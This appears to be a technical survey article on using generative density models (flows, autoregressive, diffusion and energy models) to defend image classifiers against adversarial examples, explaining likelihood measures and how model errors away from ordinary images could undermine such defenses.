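# Density Estimation as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples: How Accurate Generative Models Are and Why Their Errors Matter

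## Adversarial examples and the idea of defending with a density model

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker shifts the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph by amounts that a person can barely see, and the classifier then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, although NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists forerunners from 1988 and, against spam filters, from 2004.

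Most defenses try to make the classifier harder to fool. Others use a generative model, which learns from ordinary data how probable each input is. If adversarial examples are improbable, the defender can use the model's estimates to detect them, repair them, or classify inputs directly. How well this works depends on how accurate the estimates are, and especially on which inputs they get wrong.

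### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

A useful definition of an adversarial example must limit how much an attacker can change the input, because an attacker with no limit could replace a cat in a photograph with a dog, which changes the correct label. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the usual definition: for an input $x$, a distance measure $\mathcal{D}$ and a small number $\epsilon$, an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. The number $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget, and the definition assumes that changes this small don't alter the true class.

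Most papers measure the size of the attacker's change with one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. A common ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with pixel values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

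Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 color images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. On an image of that size, an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly can change each pixel value by little more than 2 steps. The attacker could instead use the whole budget to move one value by half its range, which would exceed the ℓ∞ budget. Changing every value by the full 8 steps that the ℓ∞ budget allows gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

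Both limits are artificial, as Carlini and colleagues concede, because real attackers have no reason to respect them. They defend the setup by arguing that a model that fails under such a narrow threat will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can find an adversarial example by computing how the classifier's error changes with each pixel value and taking a small step in the direction that raises the error. If the result falls outside the budget, the attacker moves it back inside, then repeats the process. This is a very different test from adding random noise, because the attacker searches for failures instead of relying on chance to expose them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

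Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Nobody can test every change within the budget, so a measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the share that would survive all of them. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected figures for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, all measured with the same four attacks at the 8/255 budget. These models had adversarial training, meaning that their developers added adversarial examples to the training data. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The most robust model reached 75.28%, and it classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe even this "toy" version of the problem as largely unsolved.

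The result of testing a defense depends heavily on the attack used. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attack comes after the defenders have fixed every detail, and that if they then change something, the attacker gets another turn. Defenders have often wrongly believed that they had passed this test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose developers had attempted adaptive evaluations. When the defense contains a generative model, the adaptive attacker has that model too, and can compute its gradients as easily as the classifier's.

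### Density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension

A generative model is a model fitted to a collection of examples to represent the distribution they came from. Many can produce new examples, and some can also compute how probable a given input is.

For images, that statement is usually a density, which is probability per unit of volume at a point. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that the density at a single point is not a probability; getting one requires integrating over a region. A density can exceed 1. For example, a quantity spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has density 10 throughout. Density also depends on the units. Dividing every pixel value by 256 squeezes the same probability into a smaller volume, which multiplies the density by 256 once for each value in the image.

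Here $p(x)$ is the true density of the data, and $p_\theta(x)$ is the estimate from a model with parameters $\theta$. For photographs, $p(x)$ is unknown and only samples from it are available, so every defense of this kind uses $p_\theta(x)$ instead.

The density of an image is a product of thousands of factors, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood. Stored pixel values are whole numbers, so a continuous model can reach an arbitrarily high log-likelihood by concentrating its density in thin spikes at those numbers. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) explains the standard remedy, which is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to each value. The model's average log-density on the noisy images then cannot exceed the average log-probability it gives to the original images, where the probability of an image is the density integrated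 over a cube of side 1.

To compare images and models, researchers divide by the number of pixel values $D$ and switch to base 2:

$$\text{bits per dimension}(x) = \frac{-\ln p_\theta(x)}{D \ln 2}$$

Lower values mean higher probability. Recent papers such as *StAD* (2026) add an offset to correct for any rescaling of the pixels; for division by 256, the offset is exactly 8 bits. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets the measure as the number of bits that a compression scheme built on the model would need for each color value. A model that treats all images as equally likely scores 8.00 on CIFAR-10, which means no compression. That paper's PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, scored 3.14. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (Shen, Gan and Ling, 2025) reports 2.50.

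Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to large differences in the density of a whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, so $D = 3{,}072$. One bit per dimension is therefore 3,072 bits for the whole image, or about 2,129 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). A difference of 0.01 bits per dimension, one unit in the last digit of most published tables, is about 21 nats, which means that one density is nearly two billion times the other. *StAD* compares two ways of computing likelihoods and finds that their averages on CIFAR-10 differ by about 0.02 bits per dimension. That difference is minor for ranking models, but it amounts to about 43 nats per image, which may matter for a decision about a single image, depending on what the decision requires.

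The last basic quantity is the score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the input, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. For a color image of this size, it is a list of 3,072 slopes, one per pixel value, and it points in the direction where the density rises fastest. For a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is $(\mu - x)/\sigma^2$, which points toward the mean and gets larger in magnitude as $x$ moves away from it. Adding a constant to the log density leaves the score unchanged, so a model with the correct score can still assign the wrong density.

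### The low-density hypothesis

The idea that adversarial examples are improbable dates from about the time they were named. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they form a set of extremely low probability that comes close to every test image, much as the rational numbers do among the real numbers. A real number drawn at random is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers as near to it as you like. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that, although one can write down a classifier that is wrong on exactly the rational numbers, the analogy doesn't explain why a neural network would learn anything so strange.

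Density-based defenses began with the hypothesis, stated in *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017), that adversarial examples lie mostly in regions where the training distribution has low probability, and that classifiers fail there because they had almost no training examples from those regions. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) explains the failure in terms of class boundaries, which a model cannot learn accurately in a region with few samples. The hypothesis would also explain why an adversarial example built against one classifier often fools another, since classifiers trained on the same data have the same gaps. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) compares the effect to perceptual illusions, which also work by presenting an input unlike natural ones.

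A density model is appealing as a defense because it learns from clean images alone, so in principle it does not need a list of attacks in advance. It can also be placed in front of a classifier that is already in use.

Low density cannot fully explain the errors, however. Song and colleagues found that random noise of 8 steps per pixel value also made images less probable under their model, but an undefended classifier still got 87% of the noisy images right, against 92% of clean ones. A repeated gradient attack of the same size reduced its accuracy to 0%. So the direction of the change matters as well as the resulting density. The defense can still work if adversarial examples are improbable, even if some improbable inputs are harmless and cause a few false alarms. NIST mentions another explanation, that classifiers rely on features which do not match human perception. If that is right,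 a classifier could go wrong even where data are plentiful.

The more serious worry is the word "mostly". A defense needs the claim to hold for every adversarial example within the budget, including those an attacker has selected for their high estimated density, whereas an explanation only needs it to hold for the examples that existing attacks happen to produce. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) makes the same distinction between attackers who are unaware of the density model and attackers who have access to it. For attackers with access, the relevant quantity is the model's estimate $p_\theta(x)$, including its errors.

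### Three uses of a density and what each one needs

Let $e(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p(x)$ be the model's error at an input $x$. The error harms a defense only when it varies across inputs, since a constant error would have no effect. The three kinds of defense are sensitive to different variations.

The oldest proposal, which Nalisnick and colleagues trace to a 1994 paper by Bishop, is to refuse to classify any input whose density falls below a threshold, because the classifier was probably trained on too few similar examples to be reliable there. The defender sets the threshold using the densities of ordinary images, so whether a new picture of a frog among leaves is accepted depends partly on pictures of airplanes against a plain sky. This makes sense only if the estimated densities are comparable across unrelated inputs, which requires the error $e(x)$ to be nearly the same for the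 frog, the airplane and whatever the attacker submits. If the model overrates plain images by 0.01 bits per dimension relative to cluttered ones, their log densities are 21 nats too high in that comparison.

Purification changes the input before the classifier sees it. The defender moves the image a short way toward higher density, hoping to undo the perturbation. Only the slopes and peaks of the estimated density near that input matter, so the model doesn't need to compare unrelated images, such as a frog and an airplane. The score (the gradient of the log density) must point back toward the unperturbed image, and the peak at the end of the path must not be a spurious maximum, meaning a peak that the true density lacks. If the model overestimated the log density by the same amount throughout the neighborhood, even by a thousand nats, purification would work just as well.

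Purification is not necessarily easier than detection, because a model with accurate log-density values can still have inaccurate slopes. Suppose the error never exceeds a tenth of a nat, but rises and falls a hundred times over the full range of one pixel's values. This error would not affect a detection threshold. But its slope would reach about 63 nats per full pixel range, enough to reverse any gentler true slope and create many spurious maxima nearby.

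A generative classifier replaces the ordinary classifier. It models a density for each class and uses Bayes' theorem to pick the class $y$ with the largest $\log p_\theta(x \mid y) + \log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is how common the class is. Because it compares the classes at the same input, an error that raises every class's log-density by the same amount cancels. This could happen if the model assigns too much density to smooth backgrounds, for example. Only the differences between the class log-densities need to be accurate, both at the input and at every point the attacker can reach from it.

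That difference is a small part of what the model learns. With ten equally common classes, a label holds $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, so knowing the class can save at most that much per image on average. The whole image takes 7,680 bits at 2.50 bits per dimension. If a model ignored the class, its published score would worsen by about 0.001 bits per dimension.

Rejection, purification and generative classification make different demands on the same density, so a model may be accurate enough for one of them and fail at the others. Theis and colleagues argued for testing a generative model directly on its intended task, since success by one criterion need not carry over to another. Shen and colleagues later named anomaly detection, classification and adversarial purification among the applications that a tight likelihood estimate helps with, which suggests that improving a model on a single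 scale of quality improves it for all of them. For defenses, testing on the intended task seems the safer starting point.

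## How generative models compute a density, and how accurate it is on ordinary images

Any network that outputs one number per image could learn to give ordinary photographs high values, but its output is a density only if it integrates to 1 over all possible inputs. Nobody can compute that integral directly in a space of thousands of dimensions. Each family of generative models avoids it differently, and the method determines whether the resulting value is exact, a bound or an estimate. An exact value is the model's own density $p_\theta(x)$, which can still be far from the true density $p(x)$.

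### Autoregressive models and flows

The chain rule of probability splits the probability of an image into one factor per pixel value:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{D} p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

PixelCNN applies this rule directly. For each pixel value, the network takes the earlier values as input and outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values. Those 256 probabilities sum to 1 by construction, so the probabilities of all possible images do too. The model gives each image an exact probability, and it needs no added noise because the pixel values stay whole numbers. The drawback, as Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, is that sequences of single pixels are extremely long, which slows both training and sampling and makes large-scale structure hard to learn.

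A normalizing flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns images into simple Gaussian noise. The density follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_0(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $p_0$ is the Gaussian density, and the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches or shrinks volume near $x$. For example, the one-dimensional function $f(x) = (x-5)/2$ halves every length, so its determinant is 1/2, and the formula gives a bell curve centered at 5 with a standard deviation of 2. In training, the first term rewards the network for sending images close to the origin, where the Gaussian density is highest, and the second term penalizes it for squeezing them all together there.

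For a color image of 64 by 64 pixels, the matrix of derivatives has 12,288 rows and as many columns, so designers choose functions whose determinants are easy to compute. Glow, a flow from 2018, splits its channels into two parts and uses one part to scale and shift the other. TarFlow, which Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, goes through the image in small patches. From each patch $x_i$ it subtracts a prediction based on the earlier patches, and then rescales the result:

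$$z_i = (x_i - \mu_i(x_{<i}))\, e^{-\alpha_i(x_{<i})}$$

Because no patch depends on a later one, the matrix is triangular, and the logarithm of its determinant is minus the sum of all the $\alpha$ values. The version with the best likelihood stacks eight such transformations and reverses the patch order between them.

Flows give an exact density for continuous inputs. Stored images have discrete pixel values, so researchers usually add noise to them, which makes the published bits per dimension an upper bound on the model's true value. The 2019 flow Flow++ tightens this bound by learning what noise to add, as the survey *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes.

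A model with a good likelihood can still fail to generate usable images. When Zhai and colleagues trained TarFlow with the narrow noise that likelihood measurements require, sampling ran into constant numerical problems and produced no sensible images. Good samples required Gaussian noise with a standard deviation about 25 times as large, and a flow trained with that noise learns the density of visibly noisier images.

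### Two densities from a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no output for the density. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, trace three ways of deriving these models, all of which start from a process that gradually turns data into noise. In the simplest version, $x_t = x + \sqrt{t}\,\varepsilon$ is the image $x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $t$. A network learns to predict the original image from $x_t$. If its prediction $\hat{x}(x_t, t)$ is the best possible one, the score at that noise level is

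$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) = \frac{\hat{x}(x_t, t) - x_t}{t}$$

So a denoiser provides the slopes of the log density at every noise level. Two calculations turn these slopes into a density for a given image.

One gives the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It measures how well the denoiser restores the image at each noise level, up to a very large variance $T$:

$$\text{ELBO}(x) = -\frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi e T) + \int_0^T \left(tD - \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}(x_t,t)\|^2\right)\frac{dt}{2t^2}$$

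The term $tD$ is the average squared length of the added noise, and the squared error is what remains after denoising. Images that the network restores well over a wide range of noise levels therefore get high values. The formula is exact with a perfect denoiser. Li and Yan (2024) prove a version of this for data with a smooth density in *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models*. With a learned denoiser, the formula gives a lower bound on the model's log-likelihood.

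The other calculation treats the diffusion model as a flow. Starting from the image, a computer follows the probability-flow equation $dx_t/dt = -\tfrac{1}{2}s_\theta(x_t, t)$, where $s_\theta$ is the learned score, until the image has turned into something close to pure noise. It then evaluates the Gaussian density at the endpoint and corrects for the change in volume along the path:

$$\log p_\theta^{\text{ODE}}(x) = \log \mathcal{N}(x_T; 0, T I) - \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \operatorname{div} s_\theta(x_t, t)\, dt$$

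The divergence, $\operatorname{div} s_\theta$, is the sum of the derivatives of each component of the score with respect to its own pixel value. Near a peak of the density, the scores point toward the peak, so the divergence is negative. Moving against the scores spreads the probability out, which lowers the density, and the integral adds back what was lost.

The formula gives the exact density of the images that the same equation generates when run from noise back to data, but the computer can only approximate the path with a finite number of steps. Computing the full divergence would take one derivative calculation for each of the 12,288 pixel values, so researchers usually estimate it with random vectors, using Hutchinson's method. The estimate is correct on average but noisy for a single image. *StAD* replaces it with a learned estimate that needs about a quarter as many evaluations.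 On ImageNet images of 32 by 32 pixels, the two methods' averages differ by about 0.07 bits per dimension, or 215 bits per image, even though the underlying model is the same. *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models* (2025) instead reduces the number of steps, training models to compute likelihoods in one to eight.

Li and Yan consider the probability-flow calculation harder to do accurately than their own, which uses the ELBO. The probability-flow calculation depends on derivatives of the score, which are harder to learn than the score itself, and an error early on the path affects everything after it. The ELBO requires only denoising errors averaged over random noise.

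It also matters which density the user wants. Most samplers add fresh noise at each step, whereas the probability-flow equation adds none. Both would generate images from the same distribution if the score were perfect, but with a learned score their distributions differ. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) notes that the flow density only approximates the random sampler's density, and that despite several improvements, the accuracy of diffusion likelihoods remains fundamentally limited as the number of dimensions grows.

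### Which way the errors point

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, worked out how the log-likelihood of the random sampler changes when a learned score replaces the true one. In their results, the "true" score is that of the distribution the sampler produces, so the errors are relative to the model's own density, not that of real images.

For the ELBO, they turned the known inequality into an equation. With the noise process used above, the shortfall at an image $x$ is

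$$\log p_\theta(x) - \text{ELBO}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}\,\|s_\theta(x_t,t) - \nabla \log p_{\theta,t}(x_t)\|^2\, dt$$

where $p_{\theta,t}$ is the density of the sampler's images at noise level $t$, and the average runs over noisy versions of $x$. A squared difference is never negative, so the ELBO is too low wherever the score is wrong, whichever way the score errs. The amount varies from image to image, and that could disturb a comparison between images.

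The bias has the opposite sign in the sampling direction. One can keep a running total of the log density while the sampler turns noise into an image, using only the learned score. The final total is too high on average, again by half the integral of a squared score error, but now averaged over the noisy images that the sampler passes through. The average difference between this total and the ELBO is measurable and equals the sum of the two average errors, so it is an upper bound on each of them for images that the model generates.

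Karczewski and colleagues tested this on 512 images generated by each of two diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, one for likelihood and the other for image quality. The running total was higher than the probability-flow value for every image, but the two values were closely correlated, at 0.996 for one model and 0.999 for the other. The gap was smaller for the model trained for image quality, which surprised the researchers. So different calculations with one model mostly agree on that model's own samples. But an attacker's image doesn't come with a sampling path, so a defender would have to use the ELBO or the probability-flow value.

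More training cannot fully eliminate the gap. With the usual noise process, both errors are zero only if the model's distribution is Gaussian at every noise level, which is not true of any useful image model. Karczewski and colleagues suggest that a more flexible noise process could remove this obstacle.

A defender who uses the ELBO can still overrate an image, because the ELBO is a lower bound on the model's log-likelihood, which may itself be well above $\log p(x)$. The ELBO is guaranteed to fall below the true log density only on average over real data.

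### Dual score matching

These calculations are also slow because they require the network's output at many noise levels. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) train a network to estimate the density in one step. The network takes a noisy image $y$ and the noise variance $t$ and outputs a single number, the energy $U_\theta(y,t)$, which is meant to equal $-\log p_t(y)$. Setting $t$ to zero gives the energy of the original image.

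Standard training, which matches gradients, determines this number only up to a constant, and if the data form separate groups of images, the constant can differ between groups. *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) notes that the constant can also differ between noise levels when training matches only the gradient with respect to the image.

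Dual score matching therefore trains two derivatives of the same network. During training, both the clean image $x$ and its noisy version $y$ are known, which provides a target for each derivative:

$$\nabla_y U_\theta(y,t) \approx \frac{y-x}{t}, \qquad \partial_t U_\theta(y,t) \approx \frac{D}{2t} - \frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2t^2}$$

The first is the ordinary denoising target. The second is the target for how the energy at a fixed point changes as the noise increases. It is zero when the squared length of the noise equals its average, $tD$. Where the noise that led to $y$ was probably shorter than that, the target is positive, so the density at that point falls as more noise spreads the probability out. Individual targets are noisy, but their averages for a given $y$ are the true derivatives.

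The two derivatives determine the energy up to one constant, which is the same for all images and noise levels. Guth and colleagues find this constant at the highest noise level, where the noise variance is 1,000 for pixel values between 0 and 1. At that level the original images hardly affect the distribution, which is almost exactly Gaussian with a known average energy of $\frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi e T)$. They shift the network's output so that its average at that level matches this value. Because the network has also learned how the energy changes with the noise level, the same shift applies at every level down to clean images.

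In a test on a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, where the true density is known, dual score matching recovered the energy, while ordinary score matching failed even after a correction to its overall constant. The new network also removed noise from photographs about as well as an ordinary score network of the same design. It computed the log-likelihoods of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, compared with at least 3 hours and 20 minutes for an ELBO calculation with 100 noise levels and 10 noise samples, but training took 120 hours instead of 32.

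The result is an estimate, not an upper or lower bound. Guth and colleagues do not prove that minimizing their training objective gives an accurate energy, and they acknowledge that the density may not integrate to exactly 1. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to noise that is correlated between pixels and sets the constant in the same way.

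### Likelihoods on ImageNet64

ImageNet64, the standard dataset for comparing likelihoods, contains about 1.3 million photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Guth and colleagues collected the following results. VDM is a diffusion model from 2021, flow matching trains a probability flow directly, and NFDM is a diffusion model that also learns how to add the noise.

| Model | How the density is computed | Kind of value | Anti-aliased images | Bits per dimension |
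|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Change of variables | Exact | No | 3.81 |
| PixelCNN | Chain rule | Exact | No | 3.57 |
| VDM | ELBO | Bound | No | 3.40 |
| Dual score matching | Learned energy | Estimate | Yes | 3.36 |
| Flow matching | Probability flow | Exact in principle | Yes | 3.31 |
| NFDM | Probability flow | Exact in principle | No | 3.20 |
| TarFlow | Change of variables | Exact | No | 2.99 |

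Taken at face value, the difference between Glow and TarFlow is 0.82 bits per dimension, or about 10,000 bits for an image of 12,288 values. Guth and colleagues warn against reading the table so literally. They identify three sources of variation that can shift a result by 0.5 bits per dimension or more, which is about 6,100 bits per image:

- **The images.** Two versions of ImageNet64 exist. The newer one uses anti-aliasing, which smooths images before shrinking them and so makes them easier to predict. That accounts for about 0.3 bits per dimension.
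- **The conversion to whole-number pixels.** Adding uniform noise and simply assuming a constant density within each pixel step can give results that differ by 0.1 to 0.5. Learned noise can improve the figure by another 0.1.
- **The kind of value.** Choosing a different way to compute the likelihood of the same diffusion model can change the result by up to 0.5.

Many papers do not report these details, so Guth and colleagues had to guess some of them. Even the figure for PixelCNN is uncertain, since Zhai and colleagues list it as 3.83. The result for dual score matching is less impressive than it looks because it comes from the easier, anti-aliased version of the images, and adding back 0.3 would put it near 3.66. Guth and colleagues fairly call their model comparable to the state of the art within these variations, but the variations are large enough to span most of the results in the table.

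Some of the closest successors from 2026 pursued other goals. Chen and colleagues extended TarFlow to many noise levels and compared the quality of its generated images with that of other models on ImageNet64. Zilberstein and colleagues used their energy model for tasks such as removing blur from images and filling in missing parts.

Even a table with uniform conventions could not say how close any model is to the truth. As *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (2026) explains, the average negative log-likelihood is the sum of two quantities:

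$$-\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p_\theta(x)] = H(p) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the data, which is the loss that would remain with a perfect model. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount by which the model underestimates the log-density of real images. Nobody knows the entropy of photographs, so a model with a loss of 2.99 bits per dimension could be close to perfect or far from it.

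The differences between models are more informative, because the entropy is the same for every model tested on the same data and the divergence cannot be negative. If Glow and TarFlow had followed identical conventions, Glow would underrate ordinary images by at least 10,000 bits on average. It would also have to overrate other inputs, because its density integrates to 1. The average does not show how accurate the density is for any individual image, as the climate paper points out, but a defense has to judge images one at a time.

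### Two models trained on separate halves

Guth and colleagues also ran a test on individual images. They split the ImageNet64 training images into two halves, trained one energy network on images from each half, and compared the values the two networks gave to the same images. They repeated this with 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training images per network.

When trained on few images, the two networks estimated very different probabilities for the same image. Their estimates drew closer as the training sets grew, and were nearly the same at 100,000 images each. Images with a high estimated probability needed the most data before the two networks agreed. Every image in the comparison was in one network's training set and new to the other, so the agreement means that the networks were no longer just memorizing their training examples. The images have 12,288 dimensions, and worst-case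 theory would require far more data to estimate a density in a space that large.

Guth and colleagues estimate the remaining error at about 0.1 decibels per dimension, or 0.033 bits per dimension, which is roughly 400 bits for a color image. Typical differences between photographs are about a hundred times as large, but the error is still about 500 times too large to estimate how common a category of images is to within 10%.

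The test measures variance, which is how much the result depends on which images were in the training set. It cannot measure bias, the error that remains after averaging over all possible training sets. Suppose the two networks' errors at an image $x$ are $b(x) + v_A(x)$ and $b(x) + v_B(x)$, where $b(x)$ is the shared bias. The difference between their outputs is $v_A(x) - v_B(x)$, because the bias cancels. The networks had the same architecture, training objective and range of noise levels. If that setup led both to overestimate the log density of smooth images by 1,000 bits, the test would not detect the error.

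Measuring the bias directly would require the true density, which is available only for artificial data such as the Gaussian mixture used by Guth and colleagues. They argue that the good average likelihood on test images suggests that the bias is small. The comparison with TarFlow makes this less convincing, because the difference between 3.36 and 2.99 is about 4,500 bits per image, more than ten times the disagreement between the two halves. This figure doesn't properly measure the bias, since differences in convention could account for part of it and dual score matching gives only an estimate, but the bias could still be much larger than the variance. The test also used only ordinary photographs, so it provides no evidence about deliberately altered images.

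## Why a model with a good average score can be wrong where an attacker looks

Guth and colleagues compared their two networks on ordinary photographs, which are also what nearly every density model learns from. An attacker is free to submit something else. With the error $e(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p(x)$ as before, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that likelihood training minimizes is

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta) = -\int p(x)\, e(x)\, dx$$

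Score matching, the method behind diffusion models, minimizes the average squared error of the slopes:

$$\int p(x)\, \|\nabla e(x)\|^2\, dx$$

Both integrals weight each point by $p(x)$, so a region where ordinary images almost never fall contributes almost nothing. The attacker, however, looks for the single worst point within the perturbation budget. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows 17 settings for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the attacker can choose from about $10^{3780}$ images around one photograph.

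### Errors that ordinary images cannot reveal

The error that gets an adversarial example past a density threshold is overrating, where $e(x)$ is large and positive. Ordinary test images are close to useless for finding it. If a model's density integrates to 1, the average of $p_\theta(x)/p(x)$ over real images is at most 1, so the share of real images that the model overrates by $c$ nats or more is at most $e^{-c}$. For 10 nats that is one image in 22,000. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so on average it would contain fewer than one such image, however bad the model is. (An energy network whose density only roughly integrates to 1 doesn't come with this guarantee.)

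Weighting the squared score error by $p(x)$ is hard to avoid. Wibisono, Wu and Yang (2024), in *Optimal score estimation via empirical Bayes smoothing*, give an example with two bell curves of variance 1, one centered at 0 and the other at $2^{-n}$. No method can reliably tell them apart from $n$ samples. Yet their scores differ by $2^{-n}$ at every point, and the square of that difference, integrated over the whole line, is infinite. Without the weighting, even the best possible estimator therefore has an infinite worst-case error.

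Diffusion training has this problem too, even though Gaussian noise can in principle carry an image to any point. When the number of dimensions $D$ is large, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ nearly always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{D}$, so the noisy copies of a training image lie in a thin shell around it. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, found that for ImageNet these shells hardly overlap at most noise levels. Inside a shell, the network learns little more than to point back at the training image in the middle. Outside the shells it has to extrapolate, and it does so for most of the path when it generates an image. This extrapolation is often good, because it lets the network produce new images instead of copies, but the training objective doesn't check it.

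Noise also spreads over all directions, while an attacker can put the whole perturbation into one. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ has a total length of about 2.8, far more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But its typical size along any one direction chosen in advance is only 0.05. An attack that uses the whole budget in that direction moves the image ten standard deviations along it, which random noise will practically never do.

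### How little a bad region costs

Density in the wrong place does have some cost, since the total is fixed and whatever goes there is missing elsewhere. Theis and colleagues show how small the cost can be, with an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good density $p$, mix it with an arbitrary density $q$, and give the good part a weight of $w$:

$$\log\left[w\,p(x) + (1-w)\,q(x)\right] \ge \log p(x) + \log w$$

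The inequality holds because $q$ is never negative. The mixture therefore loses at most $-\ln w$ nats on any image, no matter what $q$ is or how many pixels the image has.

With $w = 0.99$, the loss is at most 0.01 nats. With $w = 0.01$, 99% of the mixture's samples come from $q$, which could be white noise, and the loss is still at most 4.61 nats. For an image of 3,072 values, 4.61 nats is 0.0022 bits per dimension, about a fifth of one unit in the last decimal place of most published tables.

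Theis and colleagues were concerned with sample quality, but the bound is at least as much of a problem for a defense. At 2.50 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image of average log-likelihood has a probability of about $10^{-2312}$. A model that assigns 1% of its total probability to junk can therefore make about $10^{2310}$ junk images as probable as a typical photograph, while losing 0.01 nats of log-likelihood per real image. Those junk images are a tiny fraction of the images within one ℓ∞ budget, but an attacker with the model's gradients needs only one of them.

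Published likelihoods cannot rule out that trained models waste probability near photographs. This does not prove that they do, but there is a reason to expect errors in this direction. When Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians, likelihood training produced a wide Gaussian that also covered regions without data. Two other training criteria produced a narrow one that fitted one cluster and missed the rest. Likelihood training favors the wide fit because giving a real image almost no density can lower the log-likelihood by any number of nats, whereas covering empty space lowers it by only $-\ln w$.

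A mixture that is mostly junk may still classify well. In the version with 99% junk, the answer from the good part gets a weight of

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + 99\,q(x)}$$

On a real photograph, $p$ exceeds $q$ by so many nats that $\alpha$ is almost exactly 1. Theis and colleagues conclude that the junk does no harm in such applications, which is right for inputs drawn from the data. But at an input where $q$ equals $p$, $\alpha$ is 0.01, and the junk part determines the label.

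### Accurate values with wrong slopes

The mixture has large errors far from the data. As noted earlier, tiny errors close to the data can also ruin purification if they are steep enough. For a worked example, let the true log density be $-x^2/2$ plus a constant, a bell curve with one peak at 0, and let the model add a small ripple:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2} + 0.01\,\sin(200x) + \text{constant}$$

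The ripple changes the log density by at most 0.01 nats, but its slope is $2\cos(200x)$, which swings between $-2$ and 2, while the true slope is only $-x$. Between $x = -2$ and $x = 2$, the ripple is steep enough to reverse the true slope at some point near any given $x$. The model has 128 peaks there, about 0.03 apart, and all but one are spurious. A purification method that starts at $x = 1.5$ and climbs in small steps should travel to 0, but it stops almost at once. *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) warns that learned image scores can also contain such false resting points.

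The ripple raises the average loss by only about 0.000025 nats, so likelihood training would barely penalize it. Score matching would penalize it heavily, because the average squared slope error is 2, which is worse than the error of 1 for a model whose slope is zero everywhere.

Whether learning scores protects a diffusion model from ripples depends on how training weights the noise levels. Under the weighting that corresponds to likelihood, the loss is half the squared score error, integrated over noise variance. Noise with a standard deviation much above 0.005 smooths this ripple away, so the squared error of 2 persists only over a range of variances about 1/40,000 wide. The ripple therefore adds about half of 2 times 1/40,000, or 0.000025, to the loss, the same negligible amount as before.

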